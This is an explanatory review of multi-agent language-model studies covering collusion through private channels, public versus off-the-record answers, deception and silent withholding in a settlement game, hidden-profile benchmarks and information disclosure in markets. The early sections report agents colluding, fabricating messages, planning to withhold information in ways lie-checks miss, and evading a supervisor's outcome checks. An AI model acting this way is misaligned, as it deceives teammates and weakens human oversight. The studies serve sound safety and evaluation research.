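*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents in three environments. In the simplest, six agents divide up a list of software jobs. Each agent has private information about its available hours and how well its skills fit each job. The agents discuss the list on a public board for several rounds, and then each claims one job or none. The team scores more for completing more jobs and higher-priority ones, and loses points for effort and for every duplicate claim.

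Each team went through three treatments. In the control, the agents had only the public board. In the second treatment, two agents chosen at random also had a private channel, which the prompt presented in the same way as the public board. In the third, the pair had the same channel and were told to maximize their own combined reward.

Nakamura and colleagues used regret to measure whether the pair benefited. An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by choosing differently, with everyone else's choices held fixed, minus what it actually earned. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the pair minus the average regret of the pair.

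Suppose Ana and Ben share the private channel, and Cleo and Dan do not. There are five jobs, worth 10, 8, 6, 5 and 3 points to whoever does them. An agent that claims a job someone else has taken earns nothing.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 10 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Best job still unclaimed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Dan would have earned 2 more points by taking the 5-point job. The outsiders' average regret is therefore 1, the pair's is 0, and the coalition advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. The whole team's regret is its best possible total minus its actual total, or 29 − 27 = 2.

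If Dan had taken the 5-point job, the coalition advantage would have been 0, although Ana and Ben would still have had 18 points and the others 11. The measure can therefore miss a pair that keeps the best jobs for itself, as long as the others make the best of what is left. It can also rise when nobody has done anything wrong, because two agents that talk more may make fewer mistakes, which lowers their regret.

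### What 19 models did

Nakamura and colleagues ran the three treatments on 19 models. They measured the coalition advantage and also had GPT-5.4 rate how collusive the messages were on a scale from 0 to 5, averaging its answers to three differently worded questions. The table compares the two private-channel treatments with the control.

| Change from the control | Private channel, no instruction | Private channel, told to favour the pair |
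|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose at all | 11 of 19 models (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Talk rating rose by 1 point or more | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |

The 57.89 per cent (11 of 19 models) is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks, because it counts any increase, however small. If the channel had no effect, and each model were independently as likely as not to show an increase, 11 or more of the 19 would show one about a third of the time. For 15 or more, the chance would be only about 1 per cent.

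In the researchers' own tests, adding a private channel without an instruction raised the coalition advantage by an average of 0.31, which was not significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19). It significantly raised the talk rating, by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). The researchers therefore describe the effect as mainly one of communication.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 mini in 50 pairs of runs instead of ten. Its coalition advantage rose by a statistically significant 2.18 (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). But they had picked this model because its advantage was high in the first comparison, and the 50 pairs appear to include the original ten, which would inflate the average. They call the result exploratory.

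The rise in the talk rating is reliable but hard to interpret. On the scale for one of the questions, 1 means very weak hints of collusion and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so an average rise of half a point is small. In one private message sent without an instruction, an agent claims a job that suits its skills, suggests a cheaper one for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicates, as a good colleague might. Models whose ratings rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to write longer messages and to be more willing to coordinate. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rating didn't change, wrote terse messages.

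Some of the rise may also come from the design of the ratings. Two of the three questions are about whether agents tried to influence others on a different channel, but the control teams had only one channel. GPT-5.4's ratings agreed with the consensus of human readers about as well as a single human reader's did, but the check covered only 36 transcripts.

Models with more collusive talk did not tend to show a larger coalition advantage. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in collusive talk and the change in coalition advantage was −0.24 without an instruction and −0.14 with one, and neither was significant. Some pairs planned to favour themselves and then chose jobs that did not benefit them.

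### The effect on the whole team

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that pairs told to favour themselves made the whole team do worse, while pairs without an instruction made little difference. Their evidence from the 19-model comparison is thin, since the correlations are only −0.24 with the instruction and −0.04 without.

In a second environment, agents representing hospital departments schedule patients, and one agent, the provisioner, moves supplies between hospitals. The researchers tested three models with five random seeds each. When two agents were told to favour themselves and one was the provisioner, the pair usually gained an advantage, while the team's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as without the instruction. When both agents were departments, team regret ranged from 0.07 to 0.19. A pair that controls a scarce resource can therefore benefit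 without lowering the team's result, and a supervisor who checks only that result could miss it.

### Secrecy or extra capacity

The private channel differs from the control because the other agents cannot read it and because it gives two agents more opportunities to exchange information. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of these two differences. The same doubt applies to the sellers' private chat in the auction and to the private messages in the public goods game.

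A third group would separate them. It would give Ana and Ben the same extra messages, but post them where everyone could read them:

| Treatment | Extra messages between Ana and Ben | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | – |
| Visible channel | Same number, length limit and timing | All six agents |
| Private channel | Same number, length limit and timing | Ana and Ben |

Comparing the control with the visible channel would measure the effect of extra capacity, and comparing the visible channel with the private one would measure the effect of privacy. Ana's and Ben's prompts would have to specify who could read their messages.

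Posting the messages also lets the other four agents see which jobs Ana and Ben intend to take. This may lower the others' regret, which would shrink the coalition advantage even if Ana and Ben behaved exactly as before. The researchers would therefore have to report the pair's regret and the others' regret separately. They could also post the messages from the private runs, word for word, in a new set of runs. Any change in the others' choices would then come from reading the messages, not from Ana and Ben writing more carefully in public.

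Such an experiment would need many more runs. For GPT-4.1 mini, the gain in coalition advantage averaged 2.18 across pairs of runs, with a standard deviation of about 7.5. If the new treatments varied as much, about 90 pairs of runs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 2.18. Detecting a difference half that size, as would occur if privacy and capacity contributed equally, would take about 370 pairs.

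One of the paper's other experiments comes close to this design. Pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents had a private channel and were told to favour themselves. In half of the runs, a monitoring model read the channel and reported any private agreement about jobs on the public board. The coalition advantage was 3.80 without the monitor and 0.42 with it, a significant drop over 40 pairs of runs. The pair still had its extra messages, so capacity alone probably does not explain the advantage of instructed pairs. But the monitor did more than make the messages visible, because its report also accused the pair of colluding. The experiment did not include uninstructed pairs, for which the role of capacity is most uncertain.

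### Speaking on and off the record

A private channel can also be one that no other agent reads. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) had two agents discuss a yes-or-no decision for five rounds. The decision was whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. The agents' roles gave them reasons to prefer different answers, but the prompt did not tell them to persuade each other or to agree.

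On each turn, the software asked the agent for a public statement and an off-the-record answer, which the prompt described as confidential. Both began with the agent's decision. The software also asked for a survey response in each channel. Only the public statement went into the shared history, so the agent did not see its own earlier off-the-record answers, and Ben never saw Ana's.

The study then varied the relationship between Ana and Ben. In some conditions, Ana had a reason to be seen agreeing with Ben, such as a past favour or a future decision that he would influence. In others, the added history or prospects gave both agents more reason to keep to their roles. Ten models, three decisions, five conditions and five repeats gave 750 conversations. Both agents in a conversation ran on the same model.

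Ana's public and off-the-record decisions differed in 2.8 per cent of turns with no added relationship, 0.5 per cent when the context reinforced her role, and 39.9 per cent when she had a reason to agree with Ben. Ben's differed in less than 3 per cent of turns in all three cases. So neither the repeated turns nor the extra text in the prompt caused Ana's divergence, and the offer of confidentiality alone had little effect.

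The 39.9 per cent is an average of very different models:

| Model | No added relationship | Past reason to agree | Future reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues give the average a standard error of 1.3 points. They calculated it as if turns in the same conversation were independent, so it is too small, but the true uncertainty is not nearly large enough to explain a rise from 3 to 40 per cent.

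The explanations differed as well as the decisions. With the decision labels removed, an automatic classifier found that the public and off-the-record explanations contradicted each other 19.4 per cent of the time when Ana had a reason to agree, compared with 2.1 per cent with no added relationship. Some agents gave the reason off the record. In the promotion scenario, one agent that thought the evidence for promotion insufficient wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although nobody had told it to honour its sponsor.

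A divergence rate does not show whether the public or the off-the-record answer changed. When Ana had a future reason to agree with Ben, GPT-5.4's Ana sided with him in every public statement but in only a third of her off-the-record answers, as one would expect of someone who gives way in public. DeepSeek's Ana sided with him less often in public (10.7 per cent) than off the record (26.7 per cent). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's Ana sided with him a third of the time in both channels, up from about a tenth with no added relationship, so the pressure seems to have changed her answers even though her divergence rate was zero.

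### When an agent can say nothing

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Shi, Zhang and colleagues simulate agents that can stay silent, whereas agents in the debate had to answer in both channels. Four GPT-5.4 agents gather supplies for a settlement, which uses one unit of food and one of water per round and dies if either runs out. Each agent sees only what happens in its own region. In each of ten rounds, an agent writes a plan that no other agent reads and may send one public and one private message. It then moves, gathers, deposits supplies or stays put. The prompt does not mention honesty or deception.

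All four agents had the goal of keeping the settlement alive, or all four wanted to end with the most resources, or the group had mixed goals. Each version ran 50 times. The full account, Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, gives these results:

| Goals | Deceptive messages | Turns with planned deception | Turns with unplanned deception | Messages per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
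| All want the settlement to survive | 28.65% | 4.75% | 20.10% | 0.86 |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% | 12.20% | 0.74 |
| All want the most resources | 21.65% | 24.65% | 6.15% | 0.41 |

Surprisingly, agents with a shared goal deceived most often, but the definition of deception probably explains part of this. The software compared each message with what the sender had personally observed, so if Ana truthfully passed on what Ben had told her about a region she had never visited, it counted as a fabrication. Agents that want to help each other have good reason to pass on such news, and the agents with a shared goal sent twice as many messages as the competitive agents. The settlement also survived in every run in which all four agents wanted it to survive.

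The rate of fabrication rose from 5–15 per cent in the first round to 31–41 per cent in the last. Shi links this to the settlement's shrinking supplies, but notes that other things also changed over the rounds. Some of the increase may also come from true second-hand reports, since agents have more news to repeat as the game goes on. Excluding these reports from the measure would show how much of the increase was deception. Shi also reports that deception was more common in private messages than in public ones.

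The competitive agents mostly kept quiet and hoarded. Depending on the goals, between 61 and 93 per cent of the turns with planned deception contained no deceptive message. In those turns, the agent wrote in its private plan that it would withhold something and then withheld it, which checking messages for lies would not detect.

The rules of the game therefore affect what form deception takes. *When Agents Lie* (Shi et al.) required every agent to make an announcement, so agents that planned to deceive had to announce something false. In the settlement, such agents could stay silent instead.

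### Whether a private answer is what the agent really holds

Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues treat the off-the-record answer as a second output, written for a different audience. They reject the view that it is the agent's real opinion and that the public answer is a performance, and claim only that the audience changes what the model writes.

There is some evidence that private text shows what an agent really thinks or intends. Ana, played by Gemini 3.1 Pro, never sided with Ben when she had no special reason to. With a past reason to agree, she sided with him in 98.7 per cent of public statements but only 6.7 per cent of off-the-record answers, so the off-the-record answers stayed close to what she wrote without pressure. Private text can also predict actions. In the game from *When Agents Lie* where diners split a bill, more than 90 per cent of the promises that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke were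 ones they had already written in their private plans that they would break. But in another game, where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss so that everyone benefits, GPT-5.2 had written this in its plans for only 4.5 per cent of the promises it broke.

A model may also be playing a role in both channels. If it is assigned the part of a junior colleague who depends on a senior one, it may complain in private because such a character would. The experimenter still reads the complaint, and it doesn't affect the debate.

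In one bargaining simulation, an agent's private position could not have guided its behaviour. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had one agent negotiate for self-driving cars and another for human drivers over shares of a road. On each turn, an agent wrote a private target with a note, then a public claim with a message. If the two public claims added up to 1 or less, each side received what it had claimed. In one negotiation, the human drivers' agent wrote privately that it was raising its target to 0.55 to fight for its side, then publicly claimed 0.45, although under the rules that claim could never win it 0.55.

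Across 1,080 negotiations between agents running on the small model Gemma 3 12B, the attitude in the private note matched the attitude in the public message in only 44.5 per cent of 4,958 turns. The same model labelled the attitudes, choosing from six options such as "acknowledge", "dismiss" and "push". Private targets and public claims differed much less than the attitudes did. For example, when an agent dismissed the other side's position in private and pushed it to concede in public, its private target and public claim were the same 73.1 per cent of the time.

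The 44.5 per cent is not comparable with the debate study's 2.8 or 39.9 per cent. The driving agents' prompt told them that their public bid could differ from their private one and that they should decide strategically what to reveal. The labelling rules also differed between channels. In private notes, an agent's plan to stand firm counted as pushing only if the agent stated that it wanted the other side to change. Zhou and colleagues have no equivalent of the debate study's baseline, so some of the mismatch may come from the labels. They also caution that private notes are generated text, not direct observations of an agent's thinking.

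Whether private plans reflect agents' actual reasons matters most for the settlement study, because when an agent plans to stay silent, its private plan is the only evidence to examine. If the plan doesn't reflect why the agent stayed silent, the count of planned deception is wrong. Shi accepts that such plans show only what an agent reports about its intentions.

Researchers could test how far to trust private answers by having the agents make a decision. At the end of the promotion debate, for example, Ana could cast the deciding vote, openly in half of the conversations and by secret ballot in the other half. The off-the-record answers would be useful for forecasting what she does when Ben cannot see her if they predicted her secret votes better than her public statements did. If they predicted neither kind of vote, they would reflect a style of writing prompted by the word "confidential".

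## Facts divided among a group: hidden-profile tasks

In the settlement game, agents that meant to deceive often kept quiet. Facts can also go unspoken in a group whose members all want the right answer, because each knows too little to see which facts matter. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Every member receives the same few facts, which favour the wrong option. The facts that favour the right option are scattered among the members, so the group can identify that option only by pooling what they know.

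Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo must choose between the quay and the square for a winter market, and every fact counts equally. All three know that the quay has more room and is closer to the ferry. Only Ana knows that the square costs nothing to rent, only Ben knows that it is sheltered from the wind, and only Cleo knows that it has lighting.

| Who | Facts for the quay | Facts for the square | Best choice |
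|---|---|---|---|
| Ana alone | 2 | 1 | Quay |
| Ben alone | 2 | 1 | Quay |
| Cleo alone | 2 | 1 | Quay |
| All three together | 2 | 3 | Square |

If they vote first, all three choose the quay, but this is weaker support than it seems because their votes rest on the same two facts. If each of them then lists every fact they know, the group hears six arguments for the quay and three for the square, because it hears each shared fact three times.

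The group also needs all the private facts. If only Ana mentions hers, Ben and Cleo see a tie, and Ana still prefers the quay. If Ben then mentions his, Cleo can see that the square is better, but Ana and Ben see a tie until Cleo mentions hers.

### What groups of people talk about

Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of three members mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, while a private fact comes up with probability 0.3. If there are three private facts, all of them come up in fewer than 3 per cent of discussions.

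Experiments with people show the same pattern. A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, described in *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), found that groups discussed shared information much more than private information. Groups with facts divided among their members were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact.

### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, ICML 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one task, four community leaders have to evacuate a village across a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that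 a fire has blocked the truck. The hill is the only safe choice, but no single fact rules out the bridge or the tunnel. This task is harder than choosing a market site, because Ana can at least tell that her fact favours the square.

Li and colleagues first gave three tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes, and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows the percentage of individuals who chose correctly.

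| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed about half of the gap for people and less than a third of it for GPT-4.1.

The full benchmark adds five tasks from earlier experiments with people and 57 written by GPT-4.1. It includes a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time with every fact and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own facts. Each generated task has at least three options, and an agent guessing among three would be right a third of the time. The benchmark therefore consists mostly of tasks where the shared facts are misleading, so its scores are weak evidence of how often ordinary teamwork fails.

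Across 15 models, groups with divided facts reached 30.1 per cent accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 per cent after discussion and 98.1 per cent with all the facts. GPT-5 Nano gained nothing from discussion. Larger models, and models that reasoned better alone, did not reliably do better in groups.

Li and colleagues conclude that agents do not consider what others may know but have not said. In weaker groups, agents wrote things like "I agree—let's choose East Town" before members had shared their private facts. Agents in the best groups pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked for more.

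On 18 of the tasks, the software made every agent disclose all its information in the first round. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent. The agents could therefore combine the facts once they had them, which supports this diagnosis. Adding an agent that summarized what the others had already disclosed helped much less, especially with GPT-4.1, which reached only 24.1 per cent.

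### Changing the prompt, the length and the group

Li and colleagues then looked for milder remedies, using GPT-4.1 on the three tasks they had tried on people.

| Change | Agents choosing correctly after discussion |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds of discussion | 10.8% |
| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Told to be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Told that members have different information | 36.7% |
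| Told to share all their information | 46.7% |

The drop after 15 rounds could be chance, since the margins of error are several points wide. Even when explicitly told to share everything, GPT-4.1 scored well below the 73.3 per cent it achieved with all the facts. One reason may be that the standard prompt asked agents to keep each reply to one or two sentences.

Larger groups mostly gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than 1 in groups of seven. But groups of six gained more than groups of five. Each size also had its own tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four, so the trend may partly reflect differences in the tasks.

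Adding one agent instructed to dissent raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent, but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. The Gemini groups were already sharing their facts well, and the dissenter probably disrupted this.

Structuring the discussion was a more reliable remedy. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 80.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.7 per cent.

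The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the starting scores on these 18 tasks were unusually low. Without any remedy, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3 per cent on them but 55.0 per cent on the whole benchmark, a difference that the choice of tasks can hardly explain. Its gain from structured discussion is about 55 points if measured from 17.3 per cent, but about 18 points if measured from 55.0 per cent. GPT-4.1's gain is large from either starting point.

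### Two agents with matching gaps

Pooling can also work perfectly. In *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025), two agents solve a puzzle in which each position holds a piece with a shape and a colour. One agent knows the shape at each position, and the other knows the colour of each shape. They take turns sending a message and updating their own copy of the puzzle, and can take up to twice as many turns as there are pieces. If both state everything they know, they can solve a puzzle of any size in two turns.

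The table shows the percentage of 30 puzzles each model solved. For the last two columns, the software told agents after each turn whether each of their copies was correct.

| Model | 5 pieces, no feedback | 5 pieces, feedback | 20 pieces, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 4.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 53.3 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
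| GPT-4o | 43.3 | 80.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 stated all their information at once and usually finished in two turns. Most of the other models shared one piece of information at a time, and the two weakest tended to ignore their partner's messages. When the software's feedback also listed the wrong positions in each copy, Claude 3.5's success rate with five pieces fell from 83.3 to 36.7 per cent, perhaps because half of this feedback describes a copy the agent cannot see.

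In hidden-profile tasks, stating everything is the best policy because the agents share a goal and have no secrets. The same policy would have leaked confidential facts in SOTOPIA-TOM, and in some trading games more disclosure reduces the total gains available for the parties to divide.

### Asking and telling

In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) varied what two agents could say to each other. The agents sat at opposite sides of a simulated table and had to put four to six objects into the right bins. Each agent had only some of the clues, such as "these two objects belong in the same bin", and could reach only two of the four bins. On each turn, an agent could move an object or, depending on the treatment, ask for a clue or volunteer one. Agents that could ask for clues but not volunteer them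 could still answer their partner's questions.

Peng and colleagues trained small open-weight models on example games for each treatment and tested them on 300 new games. The table gives the percentage of games that Llama 3.1 8B completed. The checker is a program that discards a proposed move if it breaks the rules or contradicts the clues the agent has.

| What agents could do | With written reasoning | With written reasoning and checker | Without either |
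|---|---|---|---|
| Ask and tell | 58.7 | 89.3 | 27.3 |
| Ask only | 56.7 | 82.7 | 33.7 |
| Tell only | 37.0 | 65.3 | 26.0 |
| Neither | 38.3 | 54.3 | 84.7 |

With written reasoning, agents did best when they could both ask and tell, and asking helped more than telling. An agent needs to know only what it is missing to ask for a clue, but it has to guess what its partner lacks to volunteer a useful one. Without the checker, 79 per cent of the clues that tell-only agents volunteered were redundant.

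Pairs also did worse when their abilities did not match. An ask-only agent with a tell-only partner completed 41.0 per cent of games even with the checker, fewer than two ask-only agents or two tell-only agents. The ask-only agent could share a clue only when asked, and its partner could not ask.

The 84.7 per cent figure for silent agents that did not write out their reasoning is surprising. Because the game rejected wrong placements, an agent could try bins until one worked and learn something about its partner's clues from each rejection. A designer who wants to measure communication therefore has to make sure that agents can't learn the same facts by trial and error.

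Peng and colleagues also paired the trained agents with 30 people. The people completed 92.2 per cent of games with partners that could ask and tell and 91.1 per cent with silent ones, in about the same number of steps. But silent agents had nearly twice as many placements rejected, and people found them more confusing, which the success rates don't show.

### Knowing that the facts differ

AsymPuzl and HiddenBench differ in the number of agents, in whether agents know that their facts differ, and in whether shared evidence points to a wrong answer. Comparing the two benchmarks cannot separate the effects of these differences, but other results provide evidence about each.

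In AsymPuzl, an agent can see that its copy has blanks and knows that its partner can help fill them. HiddenBench agents receive a list of facts in random order, with no sign of which ones the others also have. An agent that assumes everyone has the same list has no reason to share it. This may be why GPT-5 solved every AsymPuzl puzzle, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in HiddenBench groups than when working alone with all the facts. The difference in reasoning settings may also have contributed.

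Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their accuracy by about 13 points, so not knowing this explains only part of the failure. Newer models also have this problem. When Babu and colleagues ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek V4 Pro, groups chose correctly in 43.1 per cent of tasks after an ordinary discussion, compared with 95.4 per cent when every agent had all the facts and voted without discussion.

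The same groups solved every task when a program steered the discussion. After each message, the program collected every agent's estimate of how likely each option was. It then chose the next speaker and told that agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or contribute a fact that nobody had mentioned. Across 15 open-weight models, a simple set of rules for making these choices raised average accuracy from 28.5 to 84.3 per cent. Removing the instruction that drew facts from agents who had said little hurt performance most. This suggests that the agents needed to be asked for their facts, which agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that asking for information helps more than sharing it.

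### A majority to agree with

In a group of more than two agents, a member with the right answer may face several others who agree on the wrong one. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models when such a minority can win.

Suppose that nearly everyone in a group is wrong. An agent with the right answer sees a wrong majority and, with probability c, states the majority's answer instead of its own. If it does so, it comes to hold that answer privately with probability a. If it speaks up instead, its dissent makes others reconsider, and it may reconsider too. Let γ be the rate at which this reconsideration adds right answers, minus the rate at which it removes them. The minority grows if

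(1 − c) × γ > c × a

which means that c has to be below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the limit is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, the group stays wrong. The limit does not exist when each agent hears only one other, because a single correct statement is then the whole of what the listener hears.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Discussion helped less the further a group was above its limit, both in their own hidden-profile task and in HiddenBench, but the pattern was unclear on a third benchmark. Telling agents to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed made them hide their views less. However, forcing four of the models to always state their private answer helped only GPT-4o mini much. The other three already gave the same answer in public and in private,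 so public conformity was not limiting their performance.

### Shared evidence for the wrong answer

The newer models had a different weakness. They mainly shared evidence for the answer they already favoured. In Mansuri and colleagues' task, five agents choose between two job candidates by counting positive findings. The shared briefing has three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. In the hardest version, each agent also has private notes with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so each agent sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger.

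If the agents pool all their notes, they have eleven findings for the stronger candidate and eight for the weaker. But if each agent discloses only the note that supports its current choice, everyone sees eight findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, so the discussion makes the wrong answer look better. Agents could disclose one note in each of three rounds, enough to reveal everything, and they knew from the prompt that nobody else had their notes. GPT-4o mini shared more of the decisive evidence than the reasoning models but made worse use of it. Agents gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off, partly because they became less likely to adopt the majority's answer as their own.

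Agents also lose facts when no shared evidence misleads them, though apparently fewer. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took decisions from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified the smallest set of facts that settled each one. They then gave each participant one fact, and a coordinating agent questioned the participants and decided. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower than when one agent had all the facts, less than half of HiddenBench's gap of about 51 points. The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and use of a coordinator, so misleading evidence may not explain the whole difference. When participants had to find their facts in the source documents, success fell by another 19.9 points. Members of real teams also first have to notice that they hold something important, a step that most hidden-profile tasks leave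 out.

A group can answer correctly without pooling all its facts. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, divided reliable information about patients and disasters among agents and checked both the group's answer and its reconstruction of the whole situation. In two settings, dividing the information lowered the accuracy of the answers by 6.9 and 12.4 per cent, but lowered the quality of the reconstruction by about 34 per cent in both. Many questions need only some of the facts, so a group that answers one correctly may still lack what it needs for the next. A hidden-profile task exposes such losses only because its designer makes every private fact matter to the answer.

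## How much to disclose, and to whom: trade, auctions and supply chains

Making every agent disclose its facts greatly helped the groups in HiddenBench, whose members shared the goal of finding the right answer. Agents that trade with each other have different goals, and telling each of them more about the others can leave the whole group poorer. Several experiments test this by having the designer decide in advance what each agent knows.

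### One decision-maker and many

Information can't hurt someone who decides alone and reasons correctly. Suppose Ana gains 1 by opening her stall if a ship comes and loses 2 if none does. Ships come on half of all nights, and nobody else's choice affects her result. Without a forecast she stays shut and gets 0. If a forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, opening when it predicts a ship gains her 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, opening would lose her 0.2 on average, so she ignores the forecast and still gets 0.

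David Blackwell generalized this idea in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). The papers show that one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is equivalent to a noisier copy of the first. Anyone who has the first source could then reproduce the second by adding noise, so they can always do at least as well.

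Public information can leave a group worse off, because other people also learn the news and change what they do. Suppose a storm tonight will wreck either Ana's stall or Ben's, with equal probability, at a cost of 100. If neither knows which, they can agree to share the loss, and each then faces a certain loss of 50 instead of an even chance of losing 100. If the harbourmaster announces which stall the storm will hit, the owner of the other one has no reason to agree. Nobody can prevent the damage, so the announcement only removes the insurance. Jack Hirshleifer made this point in 1971.

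### Too much weight on the public signal

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, describe another way that public news can do harm. Each of many agents guesses an unknown number, such as next year's demand for fish. They all see the same public signal, and each also sees a private signal of its own. An agent loses points if its guess is far from the true number, and also if it is far from the other agents' guesses. If r is the weight on matching the others, an agent's best guess is

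(1 − r) × (its estimate of the number) + r × (its estimate of the average guess)

Suppose that r is 0.5 and that the two signals are equally precise. The best estimate of the number is then halfway between them, which gives the public signal a weight of 1/2. But the public signal is a better clue to the average guess, because everyone has seen it. An agent can work out how much weight to give it as follows:

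1. Half of the agent's guess comes from its estimate of the number. Half of that estimate comes from the public signal, which contributes 0.25 to the weight.
2. The other half of its guess comes from its estimate of the average guess. If the others put weight w on the public signal, that part is known exactly. The rest of the average guess reflects private signals, whose errors cancel out, so the agent's estimate of that part is again halfway between its two signals. Together these contribute 0.5 × (w + (1 − w)/2) = 0.25 + 0.25w.
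3. The agent should therefore put weight 0.5 + 0.25w on the public signal. If the others use 0.5, it should use 0.625, and if they all use 0.625, it should use about 0.656.
4. The weights stop rising when w = 0.5 + 0.25w, so w = 2/3.

If the error in each signal has a variance of 1, the average squared error of the guesses is 0.56, compared with 0.5 if the agents had used equal weights. Each agent is acting in its own interest, but in this model one agent's gain from matching the others is another's loss, so the group as a whole benefits only from guesses that are close to the truth.

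The public signal still helps on balance here, since the average squared error would be 1 without it. It would do net harm only if the agents had a stronger wish to match each other and much more accurate private signals. Suppose r is 0.75 and the errors in the private signals have a variance of 1/16. The agents then give the public signal a weight of 0.2, although its precision justifies only about 0.06. Their average squared error is 0.08, compared with 0.0625 without the public signal.

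Many readers took the model as an argument for secrecy. Lars Svensson replied in a 2005 paper, also called *Social Value of Public Information*, that the model mostly favours openness. Morris and Shin's formula makes a public signal worse than none only if its precision is less than 2r − 1 times that of the private signals. Since r is below 1, this can't happen when the two are equally precise. Svensson considers even equal precision a conservative assumption.

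Agents give public signals extra weight in more settings than those where the signals do harm. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) shows that agents react more strongly to public information in a broad class of games where each wants to do what the others do. Morris and Shin find that agents rely too heavily on their private signals when they want to differ from each other, as firms do when they choose how much to produce for the same market.

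### Three markets and three levels of disclosure

In these models the agents reason perfectly. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could likewise count on a judge who drew the correct conclusion from each report. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, measured how language models actually respond to true information about each other. They tested ten models in three settings, with three levels of disclosure in each:

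| Setting | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade: two agents swap goods, with up to eight messages | Own values only | Also which goods the other agent values more | Also the other agent's exact values |
| Bargaining: a seller and a buyer make offers in turn for one item | Own cost or value only | Also that some price would benefit both | Also the other agent's exact cost or value |
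| Double auction: three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same moment | Own value or cost only | Also the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | Also everyone's exact values and costs |

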